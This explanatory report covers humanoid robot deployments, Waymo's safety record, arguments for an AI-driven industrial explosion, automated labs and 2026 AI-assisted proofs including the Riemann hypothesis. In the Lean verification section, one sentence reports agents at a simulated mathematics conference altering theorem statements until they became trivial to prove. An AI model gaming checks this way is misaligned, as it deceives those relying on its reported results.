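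TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a different count for the same months, 19,100 robots, with more than 70% of them (at least 13,000) for industrial and commercial use. The counts may differ because "commercial" can include robots that companies hire for shows. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) estimates that in 2025 only about 10% of more than 20,000 humanoids reached real applications. By comparison, Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports over five million industrial robots, most of which repeat movements that engineers programmed.

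Sellers collected the main deployment records. A tote is a plastic storage bin.

| Robot and site | Task | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO warehouse in Georgia | Moving totes | More than 100,000 totes |
| Digit, Schaeffler facilities | Moving totes | About 25,000 totes, roughly 98% operational accuracy |
| Figure 02, BMW plant in South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts | More than 90,000 parts in 11 months |

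Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, has disclosed the most because it plans to list its shares. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Digit works at nine customer sites and that the company lost $140 million in 2025 on net sales of $1.8 million. GeekWire reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all customers, about as much as 32 full-time employees work in a year. An accuracy of 98% means about 500 errors in 25,000 totes, if each error affected one tote. Figure reported about 1,250 hours of running time at BMW, which works out to 72 parts an hour. None of these numbers shows how often a person had to step in.

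The robots are also slow. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its latest humanoid was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. People were still faster in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoid robots into regular use in factories and supply chains through 2028. Tesla started a production line for its Optimus robot in late 2026, and Elon Musk told investors that the line would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That rate would be about a million robots a year from one company, while IDC expects the whole industry to pass 750,000 a year by 2030.

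### Driverless cars since 2009

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any learned system that acts in the physical world. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), traces Waymo, the leading company, to a Google project that began in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix 11 years later, in 2020, and then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In October 2026, six years after the Phoenix opening, it had 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

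Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the available evidence. From 2021 to 2024, they had 1.28 crashes of the kind drivers normally report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The IIHS researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't disclose their mileage.

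Remote staff still help self-driving cars. Seven companies, including Waymo, declined to tell a US senator how often this happens, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). California's regulator has since published figures for Waymo, and Hubbard analysed them in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 200 miles.

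This help takes little labour. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants respond to the car's requests for information but don't drive it. In February, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. Together, the assistants worked about 11,800 hours a week. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, human drivers would need about 267,000 hours to cover the same distance, so remote help takes about 4% of the labour of driving. This figure excludes cleaning, charging and repairs.

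Waymo has automated almost all of one physical job, but the automation is spreading slowly. Between February and October 2026, the fleet grew at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 requires the fleet to double every six months. A larger fleet also doesn't guarantee more rides. In California, miles driven rose 18% in the third quarter while rides fell 3%, and the cars drove nearly half of those miles without a passenger.

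Humanoids could spread faster than self-driving cars did, because a mistake in a fenced-off part of a factory is less dangerous than one on a public road and their developers are starting with much better AI. But Waymo needed years of further work after its first success in one city, and the records from GXO and BMW cover only single tasks in controlled areas.

### The argument for an industrial explosion

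Today, a second car factory needs a second workforce. If robots could do all the work, factories could build the workers too, and each round of production would increase the capacity for the next. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought call this *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and describe three stages:

- **AI directs human workers.** AI plans the work, trains people and finds waste. Hadshar and Davidson think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
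- **Robots replace human workers.** With current physical technology and AI that can do all the thinking, they estimate that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year.
- **Molecular machines do the building.** By analogy with living cells, such machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

Growth would speed up because manufacturers get better with practice, so each copy would take less time to build than the last. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week. Weekly doubling is highly speculative, since nobody has built the molecular machines it would require or knows how to build them.

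*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) examines the robot stage in more detail and assumes no new science. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder replaced human labour in these tables with robots and chips, then calculated the fastest growth at which every industry would still get the inputs it needs. In this calculation, output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to consumers instead of new capacity, doubling took 20 months.

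The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

Binder also argues that if robots could do all but one task in 20, workers could move from the other 19 to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining tasks quickly, which is least likely for the most specialized ones, such as installing the machines that print advanced chips.

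The calculation is good evidence that ordinary industry could grow very fast if labour were unlimited, but it can't show that labour will become unlimited, because it assumes AI that can do any cognitive job and also run robots well. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s and now perform surgery with them. This shows that robots can do skilled work under skilled control, but not that they can do it as fast and as cheaply as the people on a production line.

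### A worked example

In Binder's simplest example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. But a robot can't copy itself in six weeks, because it also needs tools, a building and electricity. The inputs below are assumptions, and only the first and third have some basis in current prices.

- A robot costs $30,000, about the average price in IDC's figures, and lasts five years, the life that Agility assumes for Digit according to Dynamo, an investor.
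- Each robot needs $200,000 of other equipment and buildings, which last 20 years.
- Together they produce $100,000 of goods a year after the cost of materials, energy and repairs. Agility charges about that much for a year of Digit's work.
- All the output goes into more robots and equipment.

If K is the total cost, y the yearly output and d the yearly cost of replacing what wears out, then

doubling time in years = 0.693 × K / (y − d)

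Here K is $230,000 and d is $16,000, so production doubles in 1.9 years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 23 months |
| The robot needs no other equipment | 3 months |
| Robots last two years | 26 months |
| Robots work at half speed | 56 months |
| New equipment takes one year to build | 31 months |
| New equipment takes three years to build | 46 months |
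| Owners reinvest only a fifth of the output | 40 years |

The last row resembles today's economy, which consumes about four fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Working speed and building time matter much more than how long a robot lasts. UBTech's robots can do only a few jobs, and at the productivity the company reported, growth would be slow even if they could do every job in the economy.

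Practice could shorten these times. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If robots and all their equipment followed the same pattern, the 23-month doubling would be followed by one of about 18 months and then one of about 14.

### Factories that already build robots

Robots have built robots for 45 years. In January 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant that ran without workers for one or two shifts out of three. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Fanuc planned to start with 100 supervisory staff and later produce $300 million of output a year with a staff of 200, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* describes a Fanuc "dark factory" where robots still build robots.

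This did not set off an industrial explosion, for at least two reasons. Fanuc automated one step in a long production process, and people still mined the metal, made the chips and put up the buildings. Demand for robots was also limited because each one could do only a few jobs, so Fanuc had no reason to use its output to copy the plant. More versatile robots would remove the second obstacle but not the first.

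Most factories are much less automated than Fanuc's. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024. It also says that General Motors tried to run a factory with no people in the 1980s, but the robots couldn't tell car models apart. Robots can now recognize a car, but people still have to set them up. Domae and colleagues observe that specialist firms do much of this setup from unwritten experience.

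Humanoids may not be the machines that change this. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that they are poorly suited to advanced manufacturing, and Binder expects factories to mount tools directly on robot arms instead of giving robots hands to hold them. The number of humanoids at work is therefore only a rough guide to progress on step 9.

Chip factories are already among the most automated workplaces, where overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers from machine to machine. People still build the factories and maintain the machines, and those machines come from long chains of specialist suppliers. John VerWey of Georgetown University found in 2021 that chip factories built since 1990 had taken a little under two years on average from the start of construction to production. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late 2024.

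Adding power capacity can take longer. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the developer of a typical US power project completed in 2023 had applied to connect it to the grid almost five years earlier. Much of that time went on studies, permits and waiting. AI could speed up the studies, and governments could shorten the queues, so five years is not a physical minimum.

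### Automated laboratories

Improving chips, batteries and robots also requires experiments, some of which can't be rushed. An advanced chip takes about three months to make. If each new process has to build on the results of the last, ten rounds of improvement take two and a half years. More robots can test more variations in each round, but they can't make each round shorter.

Automated laboratories show how much machines can speed up experimental work. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and others at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to search for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, used earlier results to choose each new batch, and found a mixture six times as active as the first ones. The researchers had built the workstations and chosen the ingredients.

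In a larger project in February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated biology laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40% compared with the best earlier result. People still prepared and loaded the supplies. Each round tested about 6,000 mixtures on average, so the laboratory gained far more from running tests in parallel than from shortening each test.

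Fast experiments also need reliable interpretation. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and others reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and heat powders, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Josh Leeman and others re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had found no new materials. They thought its software had misinterpreted many of the X-ray measurements and that about two thirds of the products were probably already known compounds.

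These laboratories support a small part of step 9. They automate repeated tests within a space that people have defined, but they use equipment that people built and maintain, and they don't produce more laboratories.

### Which routes need machines that build machines

Most routes to superintelligence could make much progress with factories that people build. Collectives of agents can run in existing data centres, and the software version of recursive self-improvement assumes a fixed stock of chips. Learning through a body needs robots, but people can make those too. Waymo's cars already gather experience from millions of miles of driving a week.

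Scaling depends more on construction. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might keep growing at its current pace until the end of the decade, which would multiply it by about a thousand. Part of that growth requires far more hardware, but none of it requires robots that build chip factories. People can also build quickly when they start with existing facilities. In 2024 Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days.

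Even if chips or power ran short, AI directing human workers might delay the need for step 9 by several years. The best early sign of step 9 would be a steady fall in the hours of human work needed to make each new robot or chip, including the work of every supplier back to the mine. No company appears to publish that figure.

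## Scientific and mathematical discoveries by agents

Agents have surpassed people most in mathematics. In 2026 they settled problems that had been open for decades, and computers confirmed the answers. Their discoveries in biology are harder to judge because somebody has to test them in a laboratory.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, in a paper on how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s (a number with a real and an imaginary part). When the real part is above 1, the function is the infinite sum

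ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

A standard method extends the function to every other value except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates this number to within about 1.1 million.

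On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes an argument with one very hard step and two easier ones.

1. Take a weighted count of the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. Over certain long stretches of numbers, the difference never rises above roughly √x. Each stretch runs from some number Y to Y^1.5, and Y can be as large as one likes.
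2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the difference higher than that somewhere in these stretches, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Claude had already tried and failed to prove the hypothesis with much less human help, in an attempt that Anthropic published in August. All 650 ideas from the first session failed. A second session, in which Claude directed about 60 other agents, led to a new result about the proportion of zeros on the line. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of the original request. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the result brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer.

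The successful attempt was guided by a specialist, Alpöge, who had been learning tools for this problem since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement, including a timeline that runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

By this account, Alpöge first worked with Claude on a simplified version of the problem, where he saw how to combine two ideas. He then found the right setting in which to try the same combination on the full problem. The approach builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument uses something like calculus, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced the calculus with a chain of theta lifts, operations that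 turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum of length X.

After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He has little mastery of some of the mathematics later in the proof, and he released it before he fully understood it.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. The failure in August and the success in November also suggest this, but they can't show how much difference Alpöge made, because the second attempt could also build on OpenAI's October result and Claude may have improved in the meantime.

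### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only in Lean. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. The Lean version has about 17 million lines, and according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), no human has read it through.

The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four reasons.

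1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent programs compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

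The third check guards against changing a statement's meaning until it becomes trivial to prove, a trick that spread among agents at DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference. The community also ran the checkers on an exported file instead of the original code, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both mathematicians ran their checks with help from Claude's coding agent, but this matters little because the results came from the checkers and anyone can repeat the runs.

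Understanding the proof is taking longer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein used three companies' AI systems to write a guide in ordinary mathematical language. Its second version is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't fully prove. However, on 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. It passed the same kinds of checks.

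### Two proofs in theoretical computer science

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about what calculations are unavoidably slow. Two similar formulas are central to it. For a table of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula contains about 2.4 quintillion products.

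The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications. The best known exact method for the permanent needs about 20 million, and this number roughly doubles with each extra row and column. The proofs show that any method for computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have Lean versions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result, "for now", the year's most important in the field.

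Earlier in November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider. The conjecture is about formulas whose output stays between 0 and 1. If such a formula is simple enough and its output varies a good deal, at least one of its inputs must have a noticeable effect by itself.

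An ordinary computer can therefore read the influential input first, simplify the formula and repeat. For yes-or-no questions about random data, this lets it imitate a quantum computer on most inputs without reading exponentially more of the data. The proof has a Lean certificate, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

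### The enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. If every agent ran the whole time, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours a full-time employee works in ten years.

A program can compare a DNA sequence with all known sequences and flag it as unusual, but it can't establish what the enzymes do in a living cell. In early October their function was still unknown, and the experiments that would show whether the finding mattered were still to come.

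The claim to have found it first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them.

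OpenAI faced a similar complaint over its Navier–Stokes proof. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. These disputes affect how much credit the agents deserve, though not whether the results are correct, because an agent's job is much easier with the decisive hint.

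### Proposals that laboratories tested

In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse described Robin, a system of AI agents that it used to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature and proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. They suggested drugs, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the results and chose the next candidates. In the second round it picked ripasudil, an existing eye drug, which made the cells clear much more debris. The tests confirmed an effect on cells in a dish, which is still far from a treatment for patients.

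Also in 2025, José Penadés and others at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how one family of genetic elements had come to be in so many species of bacteria. The team had spent about ten years on the work and had already found the answer in the laboratory, but had not published it. After two days, the system ranked the right explanation first: the elements take tails from different viruses and use them to enter new hosts.

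However, the system's material included a 2023 paper by the same team about how these elements take viral tails, and Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had already been published. The system combined them correctly in two days, which is a useful skill, but it did not do the ten years of experiments.

### Why mathematics suits agents

All the mathematical successes had a reliable verifier. The verifier can reject a wrong proof at almost no cost, so an agent can succeed even if nearly all its attempts are wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success. An agent that writes proofs can keep trying, but if each attempt needed a $10,000 laboratory test, one success would cost $2 million on average.

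Computers can also check a growing amount of mathematics. Anthropic has had Claude translate the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, and hopes such translations will save mathematicians years of work evaluating new results.

People had also posed the questions in advance. Riemann's was 167 years old, and generations of mathematicians had worked out what would follow from it and which approaches failed. Claude's August result comes closest to an exception because nobody had asked for it, but it was a by-product of work on a famous question.

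### Missing failures and costs

A case report describes successes without giving the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October. Its models solved 71% of the problems they attempted if they attempted 1,000, but 0.7% if they attempted 100,000. These rates would support very different forecasts for the next problem someone chooses.

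Failures are seldom reported unless they lead to something else. The public learned about Claude's 650 failed ideas because a later session produced a paper. Even that account measures the effort only in tokens, about 31 million, and there is no comparable figure for the successful proof. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Without knowing the cost, nobody can tell whether solving other hard problems would be affordable.

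Human contributions can also go unreported. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May, and that Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. An OpenAI spokesperson said one paper was the work of everyone at the company, which doesn't identify who chose the problem, suggested an approach or discarded bad drafts.

Selection is a weaker objection to the Riemann proof than to the other results. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Companies could guard against selection in other cases by naming a fixed list of problems before starting, then reporting every attempt and its cost.

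### How much of intelligence is mathematics?

Forecasters did not expect the proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus still forecast 2035 about a week before the announcement, and the 2040s as recently as July. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be tested definitively, including making better AI.

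The contrary view is that AI's strength in mathematics is narrow. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for wedding plans or for the choice of a research question, and agents have done poorly at choosing research questions in controlled tests.

De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that recent AI proofs have not. This is a serious point about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on AI's ability, since a proof can solve a problem even if nobody understands it. People have also since gained some of that understanding. Besides the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, experts have worked through an October proof of a weaker form of Riemann's hypothesis,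 as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

Alpöge and Claude solved one problem that mathematicians together had failed to solve since 1859. That comes closer than any other case to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, though nobody ever set tens of thousands of coordinated experts to work on the hypothesis for ten years. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to a proof. He wrote a 940-page draft of a different one without AI, but he says it has problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, the case for superhuman ability will be weaker.

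Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where tests are quick and use few resources. Training code can be tested this way, and AI may get better at improving it much as it got better at proofs. The argument is weaker for new ways of training the largest models, because each test uses scarce chips, and weaker still for new drugs. The evidence so far supports superhuman ability in parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science, but there is no comparable result in a field where each test is slow.

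Penadés's experiment suggests a way to look for one. Many laboratories have unpublished results. They could ask agents and human specialists several hundred of the questions those results answer, give both the same background papers, and count every answer. If the agents predicted the results much better than the specialists did, it would be hard to keep calling their strength in mathematics narrow.
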